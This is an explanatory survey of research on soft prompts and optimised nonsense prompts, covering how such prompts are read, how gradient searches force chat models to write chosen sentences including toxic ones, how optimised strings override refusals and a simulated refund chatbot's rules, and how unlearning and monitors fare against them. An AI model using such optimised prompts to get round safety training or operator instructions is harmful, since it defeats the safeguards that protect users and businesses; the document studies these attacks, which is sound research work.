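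Petrov and colleagues tested what this means in practice with very small models they trained themselves. They used prefix-tuning, which inserts learned vectors at every layer and so can do everything a soft prompt can, and more. A model trained to sort digits in ascending order reached 85% accuracy at sorting them in descending order after all its parameters were retrained, but 0% with prefix-tuning. When a model had learned four tasks and picked one at random, prefix-tuning could make it do any one of them with 90–98% accuracy. Prefix-tuning could also combine two skills. With it, a larger model that had learned to sort digits and to add one to each reached 93% accuracy at doing both, but 1% at counting how often each digit occurred, which it had never learned.

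So learned vectors seem to select and combine skills that a model already has. The limit is exact only for a single attention step. In deeper models, the altered output changes what later layers attend to, so the vectors can do more, but Petrov and colleagues argue that their effect is still weaker than that of retraining. This would mean that input vectors optimised against refusals can bring out a harmful skill only if the model still has it.

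Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reached a similar limit from a different direction. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, with a new coin of random bias for each sequence. The best possible predictor for this task starts without knowing the bias and updates with each flip. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of

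(h + 1) / (n + 2)

Genewein and colleagues then wanted the network to predict one particular coin, which lands heads 20% of the time. A token prompt here is a made-up series of flips placed before the real ones. With six flips, a perfect predictor's estimate is closest to 20% when one flip is heads, which gives 2/8 = 25%, and the next few real flips still change the estimate a lot. Twenty heads in 100 flips would give 21/102, or about 20.6%, and a much more stable estimate. They tried all possible series of six flips, and none made the network predict optimally, but six learned vectors did. These vectors put the network into internal states that no real sequence produced, yet its later predictions remained stable.

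Every kind of prompt failed on a different target, where each sequence came from one of two coins, which landed heads 20% or 80% of the time, and the network had to infer which. A prompt can make a predictor act as if it faces one specific coin, but it cannot restrict the possibilities to two specific coins. Even 25 learned vectors did not produce the best possible predictions, while retraining the network's parameters did. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that a frozen transformer with a single layer cannot memorise certain datasets of just two examples, whatever soft prompt precedes them.

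Success with a soft prompt does not by itself prove that the model learned the skill in training. Genewein and colleagues also tuned soft prompts for an untrained transformer with random parameters. With these prompts, it predicted coin flips quite well, though its performance dropped quickly on sequences longer than the 50 flips used for tuning. An untrained LSTM, an older type of network, hardly improved. Predicting coin flips is very simple, so this result doesn't mean that a soft prompt could create a complex skill.

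### Reading soft prompts through the model

A useful reading of a soft prompt has to be both faithful and scrutable, in Patel and colleagues' terms. It is faithful if the words capture what the vectors do, and scrutable if a person can understand the words. Khashabi and colleagues' projections were scrutable but not faithful.

Patel and colleagues tried to get both by searching for prompts made of real tokens, which are faithful by definition, and rewarding low perplexity. On film reviews with a small GPT-2 model, the best five-token prompt was 81% accurate without this reward and 71% accurate with it. They describe this as a trade-off between performance and interpretability, but the reward didn't make the prompts much easier to understand. The search found "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" without the reward and "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" with it, and optimising for perplexity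 alone produced phrases such as "Site Style Set Style". Repeated common words can have low perplexity and still mean nothing. The experiment therefore shows a trade-off between performance and low perplexity, and Patel and colleagues suspect that perplexity is a poor measure of readability.

Another method, InSPEcT, uses the model itself to describe the vectors (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025, *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*). The researchers run the model on a soft prompt and record the model's activations at one layer. Then they run it on a second prompt, which lists descriptions of other tasks and ends with placeholders, and replace the placeholders' activations with the recorded ones. The model continues the list with a description of the soft prompt's task.

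Llama 2 7B described a soft prompt trained on film reviews as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". For one trained on news, it correctly listed the four topics as technology, business, sports and world. Descriptions were better for soft prompts that performed better and for longer ones. Ramati and colleagues suggest that length helps because each vector in a longer prompt holds less information.

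InSPEcT also revealed flaws in what some soft prompts had learned. Ramati and colleagues used a dataset in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in the dataset happen to appear more often with one answer. For instance, sentences with "outside" tend to follow from the other sentence. When such a word appeared in the description of a soft prompt, the model usually gave the linked answer too often. When none appeared, it showed no such bias on average. Customers in the job application example would want to find this kind of hidden behaviour.

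InSPEcT is fragile, however. Its user must choose a layer to copy from and a layer to copy to, which gives 1,024 combinations in Llama 3.1 8B. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found that most combinations produce nonsense. To find a good one, they had to compare the descriptions with the correct answers, which are unavailable for an unknown soft prompt. They also tried choosing the layers using soft prompts with known tasks and applying them to other soft prompts, but InSPEcT then failed to name a single correct category on a set of made-up classification tasks.

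### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to translate soft prompts into text. This required many soft prompts with known meanings, so they trained thousands. One set covered 5,500 artificial tasks, each with five related categories such as star, comet, galaxy, planet and nebula. A second set covered more varied tasks, with 539 for training and 96 for testing.

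On unseen artificial tasks, the translator named 80% of the correct categories. For the varied tasks, which were harder, Kongsomjit and colleagues gave the translations to the original model as ordinary instructions and measured how closely its answers matched the correct ones. The soft prompts scored 0.70 on average and the translations 0.22, or about 32% of the soft prompts' performance. Descriptions from InSPEcT retained 13%.

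The 32% is probably too low an estimate of how well the translator works. The original human-written task descriptions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, and on the test tasks a quarter of the translations scored at least as high as these descriptions, so even a perfect translation might not score much higher. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counts overlapping words. A soft prompt trained on hundreds of examples can encode the exact form of the expected answers, which a short description leaves open. On the other hand, Kongsomjit and colleagues generated ten translations per task and kept the one that worked best on the training examples, which someone with only the soft prompt could not do.

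The translations also worked on GPT-4o mini, a model from a different company, even though soft prompts do not normally work on other models. This suggests that the translator extracts a general meaning from model-specific vectors.

The translator's mistakes can be hard to notice because they are fluent. Given a soft prompt that sorted film reviews into five verdicts, the translator for varied tasks described sorting tweets into invitations, calls for retweets and other information. It learned only from descriptions of tasks, not from explanations of how soft prompts solve them, so it might correctly describe a discriminatory soft prompt as one for ranking job applications without mentioning that it discriminates.

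### Training a soft prompt inside a sentence

Both of these methods try to read soft prompts after ordinary training. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) changes the training instead. This small project used Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, and soft prompts of four vectors. For the first target, training adjusted the vectors to reduce the KL divergence between the model's output after the soft prompt and its output after the written instruction "Be concise." KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical.

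One version placed the vectors in the usual position, before the user's message. It reduced the KL divergence by 97%, so the model behaved almost as if it had received the instruction. The tokens nearest to the vectors included "London" and a Korean word for "became". When asked what the instruction at the start of the message meant, the model gave answers such as "Rewrite."

The other version placed the vectors in the gap of the sentence "Be ___." The sentence changed during training, with variants such as "Act ___." and "You should ___.", so that the vectors had to work in all of them. This version closed 99% of the KL divergence, and the model described it as "Be concise." or "Please be brief and concise." The two versions also differed with a second target, an instruction to respond in Spanish. When asked about the usual version, the model replied in Spanish without clearly stating the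 instruction. It described the sentence version in English as "Please respond in Spanish."

The project also analysed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them into a small number of active features, many with a recognisable meaning. The table shows how many of the target's features each soft prompt shared at a middle layer.

| Target | Features active for the target | Shared by the usual version | Shared by the sentence version |
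|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise." | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Respond in Spanish | 210 | 10 | 27 |
| Literary style | 3,579 | 21 | 73 |

For "Be concise.", the five features were mostly detectors of noise and anomalies, while the 36 included features for brevity and summaries. But 36 is still only 7% of the instruction's 532 features, so the sentence version produced nearly the same behaviour without most of them. The counts also depend on how many features a soft prompt activates in total. For the literary style, the usual version had low overlap because it activated just 21 features, all of which were also active for the target.

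The literary style came from a direct change to the model's activations rather than an instruction, so it had no ready-made description. It was also harder to learn, and the sentence version closed only 66% of the KL divergence, compared with 76% for the usual version. The model's descriptions of the sentence version included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", an English novelist, and others with names of authors or characters that don't seem to exist. These descriptions capture the idea of adopting a persona, but it is hard to tell which is right.

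A monitor might also use the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error to detect unusual inputs. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct activations from natural text, so a large error suggests an input far from such text. For "Be concise.", the usual version had an error at the middle layer about 50 times that of random tokens, while the sentence version's error was much closer to normal. The usual version was also the one the model couldn't describe. The errors for the Spanish prompts differed much less, so it is unclear how reliable the signal is.

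### Is unreadability a property of the vectors or of the training?

The sentence experiment is the best evidence that training is largely the cause. It kept the model, the number of vectors and the target the same, yet the description changed from "Rewrite." to "Be concise." This is plausible because the usual loss rewards only correct answers, which is also why a search for token prompts produces gibberish. But the evidence covers only three targets in one small model, and two of them were instructions that can be written in a few words.

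Some of the difficulty probably does come from soft prompts themselves. Six vectors steered the coin-flip network in a way that no series of six flips could, so a description of similar length may have to leave something out. The model's vague and partly invented descriptions of the literary style also suggest this. An incomplete description may be enough to show roughly what a soft prompt does, but it could leave out a rare harmful behaviour.

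Projecting a soft prompt onto its nearest words seems an unreliable way to read it, since Khashabi and colleagues could make the projection produce almost any text they liked. The model's own descriptions haven't faced a comparable test. The sentence experiment covered only soft prompts designed to be readable, whereas a dishonest maker could train one in the usual way or try to make the model describe it falsely. An inspector would need to know how often such attempts succeed before trusting a soft prompt because the model describes it as harmless.

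## Nonsense prompts that make a model produce a chosen sentence

Anyone can paste a string of tokens into a chat window, while inserting a soft prompt requires a copy of the model. In 2024, Cherepanova and Zou tested how often an automated search can find a string that makes a chat model write a chosen sentence. They called these strings LM Babel. Toxic sentences were no harder to obtain than harmless ones, which they took as a sign that safety training does not cover prompts so far from ordinary text. They may be right, but the success rates alone don't establish it.

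### The experiment

Cherepanova and Zou took 800 target sentences from four sources, including Wikipedia and a collection of toxic statements. For each sentence, they searched for a 20-token prompt that would make the model produce it. The models were the chat versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, was developed from the one in *AutoPrompt*.

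Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, ran a similar search on Pythia 6.9B, an open model, and published harmless examples. One of their ten-token prompts is

> pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics Mat? embry "

where the question mark stands for a character that doesn't display properly. Pythia continues it with

> The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing.

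The model had written the same sentence earlier, when continuing a Wikipedia passage that introduced a film critic's review. Rakotonirina and colleagues then searched for a nonsense prompt that would make the model write it again.

Cherepanova and Zou measured success in two ways. Exact match is the share of target sentences that the model reproduces word for word. Conditional perplexity is the perplexity of the target sentence given the prompt, and a value of 1 means that the model is certain to write the sentence. The two measures can disagree. Suppose a target has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. The conditional perplexity is 1.11, and a program that always picks the most probable token will reproduce the sentence. If 19 of the tokens instead have a probability of 0.99, but the other has 0.3 and a rival for its place has 0.6, the conditional perplexity is lower,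 at 1.07, but the program picks the rival and the match fails.

These are the exact-match rates for the 7B models:

| Model | Wikipedia sentences | Toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 81% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 40% | 55% |

The gap is 15 percentage points in both models. If each source supplied 200 sentences, that is about three times the standard error, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

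Cherepanova and Zou also compared the nonsense prompts with natural ones, such as a plain request to repeat the sentence. The nonsense prompts often gave the target a lower conditional perplexity, because the search optimises that perplexity directly and nobody optimised the plain request. A chat model may also begin its reply to the plain request with a few polite words, which makes the first word of the target less probable.

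### How much a short prompt can specify

Short sentences were easier to obtain than long ones, and predictable sentences were easier than unusual ones. One possible reason is that a program that always picks the most probable token produces exactly one output for each prompt, so it can't produce more outputs than there are prompts. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000^20, or about 10^90, prompts of 20 tokens. There are about 10^113 strings of 25 tokens, so almost none of them can be produced by a 20-token prompt.

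But at a perplexity of about 20, only some 20^25, or 3 × 10^32, of those strings are plausible sentences, and the prompts far outnumber them. As a rough rule, prompts of m tokens can cover all texts of n tokens with a given perplexity only if

perplexity^n ≤ (vocabulary size)^m

For 20-token prompts, this allows texts of up to 69 tokens at a perplexity of 20 and up to 45 tokens at a perplexity of 100. For random strings, where every token is equally likely, the limit is 20 tokens. Even for a shorter text, a suitable prompt may not exist, or the search may not find it.

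Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, proved a similar limit for soft prompts, which depends on the finite precision of a computer's numbers instead of the vocabulary. They then trained soft prompts of one to five vectors to make small open models write chosen texts. Success stayed high up to a certain text length and then fell sharply. The length at which half the texts succeeded grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors and was greater for natural text than for random tokens. Their most refined version of the limit was still about 5 to 11 times the lengths they reached.

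Token prompts show the same pattern for random strings. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) searched for prompts that would make Pythia models write each of 100 random strings, which were 3 to 17 tokens long. They never found a prompt shorter than the string it was meant to produce.

Lengthening the prompt helps only up to a point. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tested optimised suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens that were meant to make Gemma 2 2B answer in German. On 30 questions, going beyond 20 tokens brought little improvement for the extra computing time. Writing one exact sentence is a much stricter goal than answering in German, so the useful length may be greater.

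### What the strings contain

The film prompt is less random than it looks. It contains the word "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark, which is a natural way to introduce a quoted verdict. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete "proper", "SP", "184" and "Mat?" without changing the output.

They studied 208 such prompts for Pythia 6.9B and found the same mixture throughout. The last token almost always mattered, and it usually formed an ordinary pair with the first token of the output. But most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occurred in the model's training text. Some earlier tokens were keywords, which only related words could replace, as "Irish" could replace "Ireland". Others were fillers, which had to be there but could be almost anything. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer working substitutes among the 10,000 they tried, but the average was 303 because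 some fillers had thousands.

The four researchers also marked which tokens looked important while they could see the output. The tokens they picked had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. So people can partly explain such a prompt once they know what it does. A filter would need to predict the output from the prompt alone, which is harder.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) searched for nonsense prompts that imitate ordinary ones, using 17 open models and a small one of their own. Nouns were the most common kind of token in the nonsense prompts. For the two models whose training text they could examine, the nonsense prompts used rarer tokens than the ordinary ones. Melamed and colleagues suggest that poorly trained tokens, like the glitch tokens, may give the search a stronger signal, but they did not test this.

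### Why one missing token breaks them

Removing a single token from Cherepanova and Zou's prompts cut their success rate to below 20%, and removing punctuation also damaged them. Rakotonirina and colleagues' results are roughly consistent with this. Only about 20% of the tokens in their prompts could be removed without any effect, so deleting one at random would break roughly four prompts in five. They found that 73% of their prompts could lose at least one token, but only by trying every token and keeping the deletions that worked. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different models and prompt lengths.

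Exact match also makes the prompts look more fragile, because it counts an attempt as a failure if one word of the output changes. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that many token replacements changed the output only mildly, and that sometimes the new output reflected the meaning of the new token.

Natural prompts can also be sensitive to punctuation. Melamed and colleagues removed one token at a time and measured the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. In one nonsense prompt for their story-writing model, removing the final full stop gave a divergence of 16.2, while removing the next most influential token gave 2.8. In the ordinary sentence that the prompt imitated, removing the full stop gave 14.8. A model starts a new sentence after a full stop, but has to finish the current one if the full stop is removed. It is still useful for defence that nonsense prompts are fragile,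 because some filters change a prompt slightly before it reaches the model.

### Does safety training reach such prompts?

The success rate on toxic sentences may be high because they are shorter or more predictable than the ones from Wikipedia. Cherepanova and Zou's results on length and perplexity suggest that such sentences would be easier to obtain even from a model that treats both kinds alike. Meyer and colleagues' results suggest that this effect could be large, because when success falls sharply at a certain length, a difference of a few tokens can decide whether most targets succeed or fail. A fair comparison would pair each toxic sentence with a harmless one of the same length and perplexity.

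It would also help to run the search on the same models before safety training. Cherepanova and Zou tested only chat models, so their results don't show how easy the toxic sentences were to produce before that training. Comparing the two chat models is a weak substitute. Meta trained LLaMA-2 extensively for safety, whereas Vicuna learned mostly from conversations that users had shared. If safety training made toxic sentences harder to produce with nonsense prompts, LLaMA-2 should show a smaller gap than Vicuna. The gap is the same in percentage points, but in odds, toxic sentences have an advantage of 2.2 to 1 in Vicuna and 1.8 to 1 in LLaMA-2. This small difference is in the expected direction but could easily be noise.

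The comparison with natural prompts is better evidence for Cherepanova and Zou's conclusion. When they asked LLaMA-2 to repeat a sentence, the toxic sentences had the highest conditional perplexity of the four sets, but with the nonsense prompts, the toxic sentences had the lowest. The sentences were the same in both cases, so their length and wording cannot explain the reversal. LLaMA-2's tendency to avoid toxic text was clearly present with the plain request and had disappeared with the nonsense prompts.

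Safety training may still affect how models respond to nonsense in general. The search keeps changes that make the target sentence more probable, so it discards any that would trigger a refusal. Its results show that some strings escape safety training, but not how a model responds to a strange string that nobody has optimised.

In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) searched for strings that make LLaMA-2 7B refuse regardless of the preceding text, and found several. The strings were garbled but contained recognisable words for weapons and crimes. So a safety-trained model does refuse some nonsense, at least when it contains words that the model was trained to refuse.

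In another test, they asked LLaMA-2 7B to repeat a long number, and it refused on the grounds that the digits were harmful. This version of the model was notorious for refusing innocent requests. A long optimised prompt then made it output the number every time, and the 70B version behaved similarly. The search overrides whatever the model would otherwise have written, including a refusal, whether or not the request is harmful.

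### A set sentence is not an answer

Whoever searches for a prompt that produces an exact sentence must already have that sentence, so they learn nothing new from the output. This failure is quite different from helping with a harmful request, where the user wants details they lack. A model that has been made to write a toxic sentence also won't necessarily continue in the same spirit. When Geiping and colleagues forced several models to swear, one model immediately described itself as "a safe and respectful space".

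Capable models will repeat almost anything on request. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 texts that were in its training data and 3,000 that were not, and it reproduced both kinds at the same rate. Copying text from the prompt takes no knowledge of the subject. The search that finds a nonsense prompt puts information about the chosen sentence into the choice of tokens, though not in readable form.

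A forced sentence can still do damage when other people or programs act on it. Geiping and colleagues simulated a car dealer's chatbot that was instructed never to give refunds, and an optimised prompt made it promise a refund in every trial. An AI agent that can send emails or run commands would be a more serious case, because its output directly triggers those actions. Cherepanova and Zou's success rates are relevant to this kind of risk, but much less so to whether a model would explain how to build a weapon.

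### Sentences about a forgotten subject

Cherepanova and Zou also tested a version of LLaMA-2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The search made the original model produce 66% of the target sentences about Harry Potter, and made this version produce 36%. That 36% may not all be knowledge that the training failed to remove, because some of the target sentences were false, and a model can't have learned from the books something that they contradict.

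Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed that a model has memorised a text if a prompt shorter than the text can make the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues show that this test can give false alarms. In Llama 2 13B, the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" passes the test, but so does a statement of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training ended. Schwarzschild and colleagues had found no false alarms when they tested their Pythia models on news sentences published after those models were trained, so a check on one family of models evidently doesn't carry over to another.

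Cooper and colleagues also found that, of 16 runs the search had marked as successful, 11 failed when the model actually generated the text. Researchers therefore also need to check success rates by having the model generate the text.

Their remedy is to compare each text with similar texts that the model cannot have seen. If N of these control texts go through the same procedure, then

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

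If four of 99 controls score at least as high as the text in question, p is 0.05. Only a low p is evidence of memory. For the Harry Potter model, suitable controls might be invented sentences about the same characters, in the same length and style. If the search obtained those just as often, the 36% would not be evidence of what the model remembers.

The drop from 66% to 36% also has a simpler reading. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that correct answers about Harry Potter had become less probable in the same forgetful model, though they remained more probable than wrong ones. Less probable targets are harder to obtain, so one would expect a lower success rate even if the knowledge is only partly suppressed.

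Other evidence suggests this model did retain a good deal. It answered questions about Harry Potter correctly in Russian. Schwarzschild and colleagues also used optimised prompts that pushed the model to answer but contained no information about the correct answer, and these drew out 57% of the correct responses from the original model and 50% from the one trained to forget. This is a better test than making the model produce a set sentence, because the model has to supply the content itself. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) takes a similar approach with several models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and counts a leak only when the output contains at least one correct reference to the books.

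Some newer removal methods resist optimised prompts better. *Obliviate* (2025) trained LLaMA and Qwen models not to reproduce memorised sentences. After this training, a search for prompts that would make the models produce the first five sentences of Harry Potter needed prompts longer than the sentences. The method aims to stop word-for-word copying while keeping the model's knowledge of the story, so it is a narrower kind of forgetting.

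Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a model so that individual sources of text could be removed later. During training, each source activates its own small set of neurons alongside a shared set, and what is specific to the source tends to collect in its own neurons. Switching those off removes the source. After the Harry Potter books were removed, optimised prompts were about as bad at eliciting their text as they were with a model trained without the books. This comparison accounts for forced sentences, because any text the search forces out of the model trained without the books can't come from memory of them.

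### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of toxic and harmless sentences on models from 2025 or 2026. Cooper and colleagues' search in 2026 still used Llama 2. Meyer and colleagues tested newer models, including Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, but they used soft prompts, which are vectors rather than text, and did not compare toxic with harmless sentences. Their results make it likely that a search can still force newer models to write a chosen sentence, at least with soft prompts. It is not yet known whether newer safety training makes toxic sentences harder to obtain.

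*Spurious Prompts* (2026) tested irrelevant and nonsensical prompts on models such as Qwen3.5 27B and OLMo 3 7B. The nonsensical prompts could not make the models always choose option A in multiple-choice questions, and the paper concludes that forcing such a specific output requires coherent natural language. But a language model wrote those prompts, whereas Cherepanova and Zou's search used the target model's gradients to choose each token. Each prompt also had to work across many questions rather than produce a single sentence. The result therefore leaves open how these newer models would respond to strings optimised against them.

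## Scrambled prompts that models can still read

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a search to turn short English texts into strings that look like noise. They then gave models the strings and asked plain English questions about the facts in the texts. This tests understanding better than finding a nonsense prompt that makes a model write a chosen sentence, since that only requires the model to produce the right words. Models often answered correctly, even those that weren't used in the search. Duan and colleagues call such strings unnatural languages and conclude that they contain meaning that models can use. That seems right, but much of the meaning comes from ordinary words that remain in the strings.

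### Searching for a string that models can translate back

The search starts by shuffling the words of a text and inserting exclamation marks. In each round, it uses the gradient to propose replacements for single tokens, then keeps the string x with the highest score:

score(x) = Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(original text | x, t)

Here M is each model used in the search, and t is each task that asks the model to reconstruct the text, such as translating the string into normal language. Duan and colleagues used two models from 2023, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Requiring both models to recover the text makes it less likely that a string works only because of a quirk in one of them.

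One of the texts comes from a school maths problem. It begins "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each" and then adds a single seastar, which has 14 arms. Its unnatural version opens with "Each and", some stray words and the number 7, and continues

> `seastar collected the '' kW)$, one ! 5 ! 14' starfish with sic}}_\label Carly} arms`

before it ends in more fragments of computer code and something like German. In a separate check, models translated 66% of the maths texts back word for word, and 56% of a set of invented facts.

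### Questions about invented facts and simple arithmetic

The invented facts were 100 short statements written by GPT-3.5 about nonexistent companies and people, so no model could answer from memory. The other test set had 100 fairly easy GSM8K problems, which require a model to combine several numbers. The questions in both sets stayed in normal English. As a baseline, Duan and colleagues used the search's starting point, which has all the original words in random order with exclamation marks between them.

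| Model | Facts: natural | Facts: shuffled | Facts: unnatural | Arithmetic: natural | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two models used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Average of five other models | 98% | 54% | 80% | 88% | 27% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 29% | 63% | 58% | 18% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
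| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |

The last three models are among the five that the search did not use. On arithmetic, those five did better with the unnatural strings than the two models the search had optimised them for. This is strong evidence that the strings do more than exploit quirks of particular models. Most of the five are more capable than those two, and capability seems to matter more here than whether the search used a model.

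The individual figures are less certain than the averages. When Duan and colleagues presented the text in one message and the question in the next, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on natural arithmetic problems rose from 58% to 77%, while its accuracy on unnatural ones fell from 50% to 40%. So the small gap for this model in the table partly reflects the test format.

The ability doesn't depend on chat training either. Pretrained-only versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B solved 38% and 42% of the unnatural arithmetic problems after seeing eight worked examples in normal English, compared with 71% and 87% of the natural ones. Models may learn to read noisy text from the many broken web pages and mangled documents in their pretraining data.

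### How much is meaning, and how much is noise removal?

The string about Carly contains every word and number in the original, although NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), an article from the university where several of the researchers work, describes unnatural strings as having no recognisable words. The models also kept 61.6% of their normal accuracy on arithmetic, but the article gives this figure as the accuracy itself.

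When the words are intact, a model has to ignore the junk and work out how the words fit together. For many of the invented facts, the second step is hardly necessary. For example, one fact is that a company called EcoGardens launched a sustainable packaging initiative, and a question asks which company launched such an initiative. The question repeats almost everything except the name, so a model only has to find a word that looks like a company name. This probably explains why models answered over half of these questions correctly from shuffled text.

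The arithmetic problems are a better test, because the answer depends on which number belongs to which thing. Carly's animals have 7 × 5 + 14 = 49 arms, but a model that matched the numbers to the wrong things would get a different total. General knowledge can help with the matching, since most starfish have five arms.

The shuffled baseline contains the same words, so keywords alone can't explain why the unnatural strings worked better. All five of the other models solved at least 20 percentage points more of the arithmetic problems with the unnatural strings than with the shuffled ones. The search recovered 44% of the accuracy lost to shuffling on arithmetic and 59% on the invented facts. It may have found a more helpful order for the words, or added tokens that suggest how they connect. Researchers could test this by deleting everything except the original words from the finished strings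 and keeping those words in the order the search gave them. If accuracy stayed at 54%, word order would explain the improvement. Duan and colleagues don't report this test.

They do report a comparison with shortened texts, but it doesn't settle the question. They kept only the 30%, 50% or 70% of tokens that most influenced a model's prediction, sometimes with random tokens mixed in. Llama 3 70B solved at most 28% of these shortened problems, compared with 75% of the unnatural ones. But the published 70% version of the Carly problem is missing the number 14, and the 50% version is also missing the 7, so no reader could solve either one, however good at removing noise.

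Duan and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3 8B. They deleted one token at a time and measured how far the final layer's vector at the last position moved:

importance of token i = ‖ vector for the whole string − vector without token i ‖

Tokens from the original text mostly had more effect than the others, which supports the idea that the model filters out noise. Duan and colleagues also compared the model's vectors for the natural and unnatural versions as it processed the question. The vectors became more alike, especially at words related to the question. The researchers infer that the question helps the model put the keywords in order. This is plausible, but both inputs end with the same question, so their vectors would probably become more alike anyway. Putting an unrelated text before the same question would show how much of the increase comes from the shared question alone.

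In discussing their paper's limitations, Duan and colleagues report that results were much worse when they started the search without the original words and barred it from using them, though they give no figures. So the strings seem closer to badly garbled versions of the original prompts than to a separate language. It is still impressive that models can solve problems from these strings, and it means that text can be very hard for a person to read without being hard for a model.

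### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues also used unnatural strings as training data. They started with LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, and had GPT-4 shorten the instructions because the originals were too long for the search. Then they replaced each instruction with an unnatural version and left the answers in normal English. They trained three pretrained models on this data, and trained other copies with the natural instructions, random tokens or empty instructions instead. The table gives the average scores on MixEval, a collection of questions from many existing tests.

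| Instructions in the training data | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Unnatural | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Empty | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

In direct comparisons of chat answers, GPT-4o chose answers from the models trained on unnatural instructions 47–52% of the time, so these models were about as good as those trained on natural instructions.

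The baselines make this result less surprising. Gemma reached 96% of its normal score after training on answers with no instructions. Pretraining already gives a model a great deal of knowledge, and the model can apparently learn what a helpful answer looks like from the answers alone. Instructions made a large difference only for Llama 3 70B, and unnatural instructions gave it most of the benefit of natural ones. This suggests that Llama 3 70B connected the strings with their answers.

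Training on such strings also makes models better at reading them. Duan and colleagues trained four models on unnatural versions of GSM8K problems and tested them on new problems in the same style. The models solved 31.8% on average, compared with 20.6% after training on natural problems, 14.5% on empty ones and 11.9% on random tokens. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from unfamiliarity rather than from information lost in the search.

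### Evil twins

Duan and colleagues' search rewards a string if models can recover the original wording. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched instead for strings that make a model respond as it would to a readable prompt. They call such a string an evil twin of the prompt because it has a similar effect but people can't read it.

After a readable prompt p\*, a model gives every possible response d some probability. A good twin p should lead to nearly the same probabilities, so the search tries to minimise the KL divergence between the two:

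KL(p\* ‖ p) = average over responses d to p\* of [ log P(d | p\*) − log P(d | p) ]

Suppose a model answers a prompt with "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. A candidate that leads to 60% "yes" and 40% "no" has a divergence of 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. A candidate that leads to 90% and 10% has a divergence of about 0.04, so it is the better twin.

A chat model has far too many possible responses to list, so Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 responses to the readable prompt and averaged over those. The first term in the formula doesn't depend on the twin, so the search can ignore it and simply maximise

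Σ_i log P(d_i | p)

In other words, it looks for the prompt most likely to have produced the 100 sampled responses. It needs only the responses, not the prompt behind them. For comparison, Melamed and colleagues showed GPT-4 the same responses and asked it to guess the prompt. One of their examples, for Vicuna 7B, is short enough to examine closely:

| | Prompt | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Name two ways to aerate soil. | 0 |
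| GPT-4's guess | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 |
| Evil twin | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |

A divergence of 3.7 means that a typical response is about 40 times less probable after the twin than after the original. The divergence adds up over the whole response, so in a 100-token response each token is only about 4% less probable on average. After GPT-4's guess, the response is about 270 million times less probable, partly because the guess leaves out the request for two ways.

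The twin does seem to include a request for two ways, since it contains "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". Melamed and colleagues began many of their searches from GPT-4's guess, so "aerate soil" could be left over from that guess, but neither "ways" nor "két" appears in it. The search apparently found both words because they made the sampled responses more probable. So at least part of this twin is a translation into a mixture of languages rather than noise.

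When the search started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt, the resulting twin was closer to the original than the guess was in 92% of cases, across 100 prompts. When it started from arbitrary tokens, that figure was only 54%. Rewarding fluent text or limiting the search to common English tokens made the twins look less strange but didn't bring them closer to the original.

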